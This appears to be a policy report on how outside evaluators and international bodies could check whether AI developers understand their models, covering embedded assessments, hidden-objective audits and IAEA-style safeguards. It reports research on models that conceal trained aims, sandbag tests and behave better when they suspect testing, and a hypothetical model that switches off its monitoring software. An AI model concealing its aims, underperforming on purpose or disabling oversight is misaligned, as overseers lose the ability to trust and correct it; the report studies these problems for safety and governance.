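Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information. Anthropic also decides what falls within those categories.

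On 5 November, METR published its first major assessment under this kind of access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

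Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, even though older terms let the company veto the whole review. That review was based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. METR's later team had more access and therefore better evidence, but Anthropic wanted to keep much of that evidence from its rivals. An international inspectorate would face the same problem, made harder because some of its staff would come from rival states.

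OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 12 September, Altman promised evaluators "employee level" access. Companies including Anthropic also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but reached the same view.

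Each organisation has a limited task. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz likens to contract work.

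OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the lack of confirmation limits its conclusions. The restriction on using conversations protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistake published as fact, but a conversation may be the only evidence of neglect.

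*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a concern. It also recommends giving evaluators the same access as the developer's own staff doing similar work. Neither programme fully meets these recommendations. Anthropic's offer comes close on access, while OpenAI's pilot consists of separate projects with set subjects.

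The evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships with companies had affected its work. It had objected only to redactions that passed a relatively high bar, and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, though it stood by its conclusions. To address companies shopping around for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic's June framework would have a government agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. A common industry fund could pay them. Anthropic aims to have a fuller proposal on funding, access and independence by 15 December.

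Even a perfectly independent evaluator could learn little more than the company knows. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Closing that gap does not help if the company's own understanding is poor. In METR's November assessment, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it.

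An evaluator inside the company can be very useful for detecting neglect, even without understanding the model any better than its developers do. An evaluator who saw OpenAI's early warnings in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, could have asked who was investigating them and what the investigation had found.

### Predicting results in advance

An inspector could also ask a developer to predict what its model will do. For example, the inspector could write 100 new scenarios and ask the developer's staff to estimate, without access to the model, the probability that it will break a rule in each one. The inspector would then run the scenarios on the model and score the forecasts.

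A common way to score predictions is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the model broke the rule and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the model breaks a rule in 20 of the 100 scenarios. Staff who know only that overall rate will answer 20 per cent every time and score 0.16. Staff who know what provokes the model might give 70 per cent for those 20 scenarios and 5 per cent for the other 80, which scores 0.02. The difference between the two scores measures how well the second group can tell which scenarios will lead the model to break the rule.

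Developers can already predict some aspects of a model's performance. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast the model's average error in predicting text by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. Some abilities were harder to predict. On one reasoning test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Forecasts of average performance are also of little use for predicting whether an agent will attack another company.

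A developer could pass a prediction test without being able to explain its system's behavior. It could train a second AI system on thousands of past results and use that system to make the predictions. These might be excellent for familiar kinds of scenario but fail on a new kind, and nobody at the company would know why. An inspector could reduce this problem by writing unusual scenarios, but would have to guess which conditions the model will face in real use.

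### Finding a planted flaw

Asking a developer to find a planted flaw comes closer to testing whether it can explain its system. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a secret aim and asked teams of researchers to discover it.

The aim was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. Real reward models have flaws, such as scoring long answers above accurate ones. Marks and colleagues wrote fictional documents about 52 such flaws, including a supposed bias toward recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on them. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired the general aim of getting high scores. Further training taught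 it to conceal this aim when asked.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. They used interpretability, searches of the training data and conversations designed to expose the aim. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, it is unclear how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill or luck. The result is still a good reason to give an inspector more access than a customer has.

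The task was also easier than a real investigation in one respect. The training data contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited, whereas a developer whose model picks up a bad aim by accident will have no such documents to find.

Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents investigate the same model. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining many agents' findings raised this to 42 per cent. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. Their AI investigator had much more difficulty finding behaviours planted through examples of conduct than those planted through documents, the method Marks and colleagues used.

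In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied another kind of concealment, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Training a model on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an inspector who relied on this method could wrongly accuse a developer.

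### What interpretability can establish

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei imagined something like a brain scan for AI that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic still has until 2027 to meet its target of reliably detecting most problems, but the published experiments fall well short of that. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their AI investigator did best with tools that only let it question a model, though interpretability tools helped in some cases.

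Some specialists have lowered their ambitions. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to using whatever methods make progress on a particular safety problem. Goodfire's work at OpenAI will also use interpretability for a practical purpose, monitoring and debugging training runs.

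Interpretability works best on specific questions. If researchers suspect that an internal pattern causes a behaviour, they can suppress the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, they have strong evidence about what causes that behaviour in those conditions. Researchers cannot use this method to show that a model has no hidden aims, because they do not know all of its patterns and could miss the one that matters. A developer could therefore use interpretability to support its claim to have explained a known failure, but an inspector should not accept a search that finds no problems as proof that there are no other failures.

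In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* that a leading model often considered the possibility that it was being tested. This may not affect how a model behaves. But suppose a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test, and it suspects one in 95 out of 100 test scenarios. It will misbehave in at most five of them, so its developer will report good behaviour in at least 95 per cent of cases. In ordinary use, where it seldom suspects a test, it could misbehave most of the time.

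Researchers can address this error by making tests more realistic, studying records of real use, or intervening inside the model. More tests of the same kind would not correct it. Anthropic intervened inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported the results in the system card published with the model in 2025. When its researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, so its good behaviour in those tests had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

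### A rule that an inspector could apply

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June 2026 that governments should have the power to block unsafe frontier models, as aviation regulators can with aircraft. A regulator with that power needs a test with a yes-or-no result.

Before a developer uses a new model, even for its own research, the inspector makes 20 copies of it on the developer's premises. The inspector trains a different hidden flaw into each of ten copies and gives the other ten a similar amount of harmless training, so that the developer can't identify the flawed copies just by looking for changes. The developer's staff then have two weeks to examine all 20 copies with any method they like. They pass if they correctly describe the planted flaw in at least eight of the ten flawed copies and wrongly report a planted flaw in at most one of the other ten. If they find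 a flaw that all 20 copies share, it comes from the original model, and they must fix it.

The test separates good developers from poor ones fairly well. If each search is independent, staff who can find 90 per cent of planted flaws have a 93 per cent chance of finding at least eight out of ten, while staff who can find 60 per cent have a 17 per cent chance. The limit on false reports stops staff from passing by declaring every copy faulty. Nor could a developer pass by relabelling its budget or writing a good report.

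The rule's weak point is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared a model before and after narrow extra training and could tell what the training had been about from the clear traces it left inside the model. A developer could pass every year by building a team that is expert at spotting such traces. But if a flaw developed gradually over the whole of the original training, the team would have no earlier, healthy copy to compare.

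## What international bodies have been proposed, and what would each do?

A test for planted flaws would need somebody to run it and somebody to act when a developer failed it. Since 2023, researchers, company leaders and former officials have proposed dozens of international bodies for AI. Most proposals are brief, but a few give enough detail to infer how the body would treat a developer that does not understand its own system. These detailed proposals differ mainly in whether the body would inspect governments, companies or computer chips.

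### The first calls for an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023, three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They wanted an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and limit how companies release their models. Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and named the IAEA as one possible model. The Elders, a group of former presidents and senior officials, also called for global cooperation. Its chair, former Irish president Mary Robinson, compared the moment to the start of the nuclear age in 1945.

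Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recalls that these calls had no substantive proposal behind them at the time and that critics attacked the idea. Researchers soon began to supply the details.

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to advanced systems, especially in poorer countries. An AI Safety Project, modeled on the European particle physics laboratory CERN, would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power and advanced models to study.

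The safety project would do most to improve understanding, because its staff could investigate why models behave as they do. But Ho and colleagues doubted that companies would give it enough access to their models, and were unsure whether it was worth taking safety researchers away from the leading companies. Only the governance organization could catch a careless developer, but its standards might not keep up with the technology, and states might need an incentive to join.

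*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new bodies and sorts them into seven types by what the body would do: build scientific agreement, build political agreement, coordinate regulation, enforce rules, respond to emergencies, conduct joint research or share the benefits of AI. The more detailed proposals usually combine several of these functions.

### Certifying states

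In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own companies, an approach known as jurisdictional certification.

Member states would agree on minimum safety standards for frontier AI. Each state would write the standards into its own law and set up a regulator to supervise the companies in its territory. The organisation would examine each state's laws and regulator, and certify the state if both met the standards. To enforce the standards, states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling those countries the specialised chips that AI developers need.

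Trade sanctions often fail because each country would like the others to bear the cost. If Brazil lost its certification and Japan wanted to keep trading with it, Japan could quietly do so under an ordinary sanctions regime. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that Japan would risk its own access to AI markets if it ignored the ban. Sanctions normally require states to act together, but under this proposal they would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

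The design is attractive partly because companies would deal mainly with their own country's regulator, so the United States would not have to admit foreign inspectors to its leading laboratories. A small country without expert staff could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. Similar arrangements already exist in aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering. Trager and colleagues wanted a summit to set milestones, with agreement on the regime's structure within six months. They thought a smaller group of states could start before the rest.

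One gap is that the scheme covers only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector and thought military arms control would take longer. But a government could avoid the standards by moving a project into its defence ministry.

The scheme also relies on regulators who may want to protect a successful national company. The organisation would have to notice when a regulator with good laws and qualified staff was approving models it should have stopped. Certification also does not by itself show that developers understand their models. A state could lose its certification for letting developers skip a test of their understanding, but only if the minimum standards required such a test. If the standards required only a published report,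 a state could stay certified even if none of its developers understood their models.

### Inspecting companies and computing clusters

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would focus on companies and their clusters (the large groups of linked chips on which they train models) rather than on governments. He sees this as a difference of degree from Trager's organisation, since both would work alongside national regulators.

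Oversight would start with national rules, which would require a company planning a very large training run to notify its government and submit a risk assessment, possibly a safety case. In time, the regulator could block the run if the assessment did not satisfy it. Independent evaluators would test the model during and after training, and the regulator would decide whether the company could release it. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, further training or stronger protections.

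The international agency would turn these national rules into common standards and check whether companies and states followed them. Belfield would start with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the documents they had promised. If a company's policy required a certain level of protection against hackers for its newest model, the agency would check that the company had provided it. Remote monitoring of chips would come later, followed by visits to the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only a random sample of chips for tampering.

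Like the IAEA, the agency would promote the technology it supervised, for example by helping countries acquire skills and computing power. This would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

Members of a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would enforce the standards by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that failed to meet them. Belfield modelled it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards. A state that came back into compliance could buy the chips again. Chip tracking could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

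Belfield thought an agency of the United States and its allies was more likely than one that also included China. Such an agency would leave out the only other country near the frontier of AI development, and its members might be reluctant to accept limits that did not apply to Chinese developers. He also expected the institutions to take years or decades to build.

The design assumes that better models will need ever larger training runs. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if large clusters became less important, either because algorithms improved or because training could be spread across many sites. An agency that watched only the largest clusters could then miss a dangerous model.

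### Limiting the size of training runs

Most proposals use the amount of compute in a training run to decide which models need attention. They usually measure it in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Regulators can estimate the total before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

Proposals differ on where to set the threshold, and the highest figure below is 100,000 times the lowest. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found figures from 10²¹ operations, in a treaty drafted by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI. Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴. Belfield describes 10²⁶, which the United States used in a 2023 executive order, as an emerging standard.

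Some researchers would add other measures, such as the number of weights in a model or the quality of its training data. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and three co-authors, recommends compute over the number of weights because compute is easier to monitor. But compute is a poor measure of how well a developer understands a model, since a developer may understand a large model better than a small one.

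In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) centre their design on limits on scale. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could lead to human extinction. They want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, until researchers can make it safe.

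The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of the Executive Council that governs it, and other powerful states could join later. Nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit should be low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

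The agreement would also require owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 could reach the threshold for monitored training, 10²² operations, in about a week, but would need two years to reach the threshold for prohibited training, 10²⁴.

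Limits on compute would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level at which monitoring starts. They therefore also propose banning research that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary here.

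Enforcement would start with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could take other steps to disrupt a project, as states have sometimes done against weapons programmes.

Scher and colleagues want this agreement partly because nobody can fully explain or predict how AI systems behave. The conditions for lifting the restrictions could include a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, and wide agreement about which methods work. But no single company could earn an exemption by understanding its own model. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations would break the rules and training one with 10²¹ would comply, however well the developer understood the model.

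### Judging the risk of each model

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would use compute only to choose which models to examine. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. Public evaluators with access to a model's internal workings would test every model above the threshold at intervals during development. If the institutes concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its developer paused work on it.

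Private auditors would examine each developer's security, risk management procedures and safety culture, meaning how seriously its staff and managers take safety. The IAEA assesses safety culture at nuclear plants by visiting, reading documents and interviewing staff. An auditor who did the same at an AI company might learn that the company had cut an investigation short to meet a launch deadline, which would not show up in the model's test results.

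The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian AI, and Scholefield and colleagues say it would have to include the United States and China to be effective. The states themselves would enforce a pause. An international inspectorate might carry out some inspections to reduce suspicion between them, but it could not stop a project.

Whether the treaty penalised poor understanding would depend on who had to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. This puts the burden on the developer, who would probably fail to convince the institutes without being able to explain a dangerous behaviour. But Scholefield and colleagues also write that a pause follows if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. Inconclusive evidence would give the institutes a reason to stop the model under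 the first standard, but would not clearly require a pause under the second.

Researchers disagree about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, assumes that policymakers will need convincing evidence of danger before they intervene. He suggests experiments such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil argue that a developer should have to show evidence that its system is safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries. Under Righetti's approach, a developer could benefit from ignorance, because a danger is hard to prove if nobody has investigated it. Miotti and Wasil's approach removes that benefit but may block harmless models if nobody can demonstrate that they are safe.

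*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, proposes that states first sign a broad treaty on AI's benefits, its risks and how to make decisions about it. They would then negotiate separate agreements, called protocols, on particular problems. Countries could sign a protocol on catastrophic risks quickly without settling their disagreements about how to share the profits from AI.

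The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems in the lowest tier would need no international rules. In the second tier, everyone who developed or used a system would need a licence that met common standards. Only an international laboratory could develop and run systems in the third tier. Nobody could build a system in the fourth tier until better safety methods had lowered its risk.

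Five institutions would run the arrangement. A commission of scientists would estimate risks, and a political council would set the limits for each tier and decide on enforcement. An agency would write standards, accredit the organisations that issue licences, and monitor states and companies. The fourth is the joint laboratory. An adjudicator would settle disputes and recommend penalties to the council.

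Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the laboratory partly to prevent companies or countries from cutting corners on safety to stay ahead of competitors. If only the laboratory were allowed to build the most dangerous systems, it would have no lawful rival and so less reason to hurry. Under Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, a joint laboratory would develop models above 10²³ operations, and nobody, not even the laboratory, could go beyond 2.5 × 10²⁵. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for such a laboratory.

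When scientists cannot agree on how dangerous a system is, Cass-Beggs and colleagues' protocol would have them produce a reasonable range of estimates, and regulators would act on the most cautious ones. A developer that reduced the uncertainty could therefore qualify for a more lenient tier. Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect this to give developers a reason to improve the science of measuring risk.

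### Proposals from 2026

In September 2026, Amodei ranked possible agreements between democracies and authoritarian governments, particularly China, by how hard they would be to reach. ABC News reported that he considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement.

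The ban would restrict only what people do with AI, and pre-release tests could miss a tendency that nobody had thought to test for. A speed limit would more directly address the neglect that competition causes, although it would not require anyone to understand AI systems. If every developer had to slow down, a company that spent three months investigating a strange result would fall less far behind. Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares the idea to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with its deterrent.

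Former diplomats and officials have also addressed the subject. In July, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, launched a report on a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. Greminger (2026), who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, welcomed the report and warned that AI was developing much faster than governments' ability to regulate it. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Üzümcü used to lead the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects private chemical plants as well as military sites.

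*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that rules can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If so, an international body could check whether developers followed agreed procedures even before anyone could reliably measure how well AI systems are understood.

### Whether any design would punish neglect

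The five most detailed designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who is inspected | What triggers action | Who decides | Who punishes | Is lack of understanding a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | States, whose regulators supervise companies | A state falls short of the minimum standards | The organisation | Other states, through trade bans | Only if the standards require understanding |
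| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Companies and their computing clusters | A company or state breaks the common standards | National regulators and the agency | National governments, and states that export chips | No, but a regulator could refuse permission if it was unsure of the risk |
| Agreement led by the United States and China (Scher and colleagues) | Owners of chips, and AI researchers | Training above the limit, unmonitored chips or banned research | The Executive Council and member states | Member states | No |
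| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Large models and their developers | The institutes find an unacceptable risk | National AI safety institutes | The states in the treaty | No, but a developer may have to convince the institutes |
| Framework convention and safety protocol (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | States and companies | A system's estimated risk is too high for its tier | The council, with scientific advice | States, with sanctions decided by the council | No, but uncertainty can put a system in a stricter tier |

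None of the five proposals makes it an offence simply to fail to understand an AI system. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would restrict scale and research regardless of what a developer knows. Those by Belfield, Scholefield and Cass-Beggs could penalise a lack of understanding indirectly, because a developer that cannot show its model is safe may not get permission to continue.

Miotti and Wasil come closer to a direct duty to understand AI systems. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the pair would ideally require developers to prove that they understand, for example, how a system reaches its conclusions. But the pair acknowledge that this is impossible in practice, and suggest that regulators may have to assess more broadly whether the risks stay below a certain level.

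Refusing a licence has an advantage over punishment because the regulator needs only to find the evidence of safety insufficient, without judging what a careful company would have discovered. The developer loses time and sales, which gives it a commercial reason to investigate, and can apply again when it knows more.

The disadvantage is that a refusal treats careful and careless developers alike. A company that spent a year studying a strange behaviour without success would be refused just like one that never tried. Belfield goes a little further for training runs that break the rules. Regulators would halt them, and the companies responsible might face sanctions depending on how much they were to blame. Under a similar rule, regulators could refuse any model whose safety was in doubt and also fine developers that had ignored warnings.

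### One developer under two of the designs

Suppose a company called Brandt has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. In 6 of 2,000 internal tests, the model switched off the software recording its actions, then finished its task normally. The staff cannot explain this. They give the model more training, and the behaviour does not appear in another 2,000 tests. Either the training has removed the tendency, or the model has learned to recognise the tests. A proper investigation would take three months, and a rival plans to release its own model in one month.

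Even if the model cannot recognise the second round of tests, no failures in 2,000 tests means the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.15 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it could switch off its monitoring up to 1,500 times a day.

Under Trager and colleagues' system, Brandt applies to its national regulator. Suppose the international standards require developers to report dangerous behaviour and show that they have corrected it. Brandt submits both sets of results, and the regulator accepts them. Brandt then releases its model without explaining the behaviour, and neither the company nor its government has broken a rule.

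Now suppose the standards also require an explanation of any attempt to avoid monitoring. The regulator should refuse to approve Brandt's model, but Brandt is the country's most valuable company, and the government tells the regulator to approve it. When the International AI Organization next reviews the country, it finds out and withdraws the country's certification. Other states stop buying products that depend on the country's AI and stop selling it advanced chips. This gives the government a strong reason to overrule Brandt, but the trade bans also hurt every other AI company in the country, including those that investigated their models properly. By then, Brandt may have been selling the model for months.

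Under the convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose, an accredited licensing body would consider Brandt's application with advice from the scientific commission. The convention sets no numerical limits for its tiers, so suppose the council lets companies build only systems with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. Scientists who believe the extra training worked put the risk at 1 in a million. Others, who suspect the model has learned to recognise tests, put it at 1 in 10,000.

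The licensing body uses the higher figure, which is ten times the limit, and refuses the licence. The model now belongs in the third tier, where only the joint laboratory may run it. Brandt can give up the product or carry out the three-month investigation.

Suppose Brandt investigates and finds that the recording software slowed the model down, and that an early stage of training had rewarded speed. Its researchers identify the internal pattern behind the behaviour and show that the extra training removed it, even in tests that the model does not recognise as tests. The most cautious estimate falls to 1 in 500,000, and Brandt gets its licence, so it can now sell a product that it could not sell before the investigation. Its rival has to meet the same standard, so Brandt has less reason to fear losing three months.

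This outcome depends on Brandt having found the behaviour. A competitor with a similar model might not run the 2,000 tests and so have nothing to report. Its application could then look better than Brandt's under the system of Trager and colleagues, unless the standards required those tests. The scientific commission could treat the missing tests as a source of uncertainty and raise its highest estimate, so that the competitor would gain nothing by skipping them. But if the commission did this for every test that nobody had run, it might find that no frontier model qualified for a licence. Cass-Beggs and colleagues ask whether anyone can give the necessary assurance about a technology without precedent.

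## How does the IAEA work, and what has happened when states defied it?

Two parts of the IAEA's work are relevant to an international AI body. Under its safeguards, inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its nuclear safety programme helps states prevent accidents. Inspectors have legal rights under safeguards, but the safety programme depends mostly on states' consent.

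### From a declaration to the Security Council

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promises not to acquire any and must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It then declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant that handles it. Each plant regularly measures its stock of material and submits an itemised list of the type, form, amount and location.

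Inspectors check these lists much as an auditor checks a shop's stock. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300, ships out 280 and has 517 at the end. It should have 520, so 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. The shortfall may only reflect imprecise measurements. If the calculation has a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 kilograms, a plant that has lost nothing will appear to have lost 3 kilograms or more about 7 per cent of the time.

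The IAEA judges how much a shortfall matters by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material needed to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also has a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect the diversion of that amount, which is one month for highly enriched uranium. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of this goal in a letter after losing access to the country's stockpile.

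| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

Accounting works less well at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with a 1 per cent error, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also install cameras, put seals on containers and take swabs, since microscopic particles can show what a plant has processed.

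*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency's analysts compare a state's own reports, what inspectors collect, and other evidence such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other states. A state that wants to hide something has to keep its story consistent with all three.

A comprehensive agreement mainly gives inspectors access to places that the state has declared. States can also adopt the Additional Protocol, which requires them to report on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. The protocol also lets inspectors visit many more locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, to look for undeclared activity.

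If the inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the IAEA's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can vote to find the state in non-compliance. If it does, the agency's statute requires it to report the finding to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by four Western governments, stresses this obligation.

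The IAEA can cut off technical help or suspend a state's membership rights, but it cannot impose sanctions or stop a weapons programme. The Security Council can order sanctions that bind all UN members, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) concludes that enforcement often depends on the wishes of individual countries, especially the great powers.

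### Coverage and resources

In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025), but coverage was uneven. *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) reports that 182 of the states had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had the Additional Protocol in force. The agency was confident that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 states. For 61 others with the protocol, it could vouch for the declared material but was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material.

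The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. They accept safeguards only on civilian facilities that they choose to offer. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty but accept inspections of particular facilities.

The agency has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of just over €400 million a year, which has to cover all its work, from inspections to cancer treatment in poorer countries. Massimo Aparo, the head of safeguards, told the IAEA's news service that his inspectors' workload would keep growing as more countries turned to nuclear power. But members have held the budget at zero nominal growth, so inflation reduces what it can buy. In June 2026, the EU (2026) told the Board it was deeply concerned that the agency had money for operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not yet paid that year's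 contributions.

An AI inspectorate funded the way the IAEA is would be vulnerable to the states it inspects. A large contributor could weaken it by paying late, without breaking any rule about AI.

### Nuclear safety and the duty to understand a system

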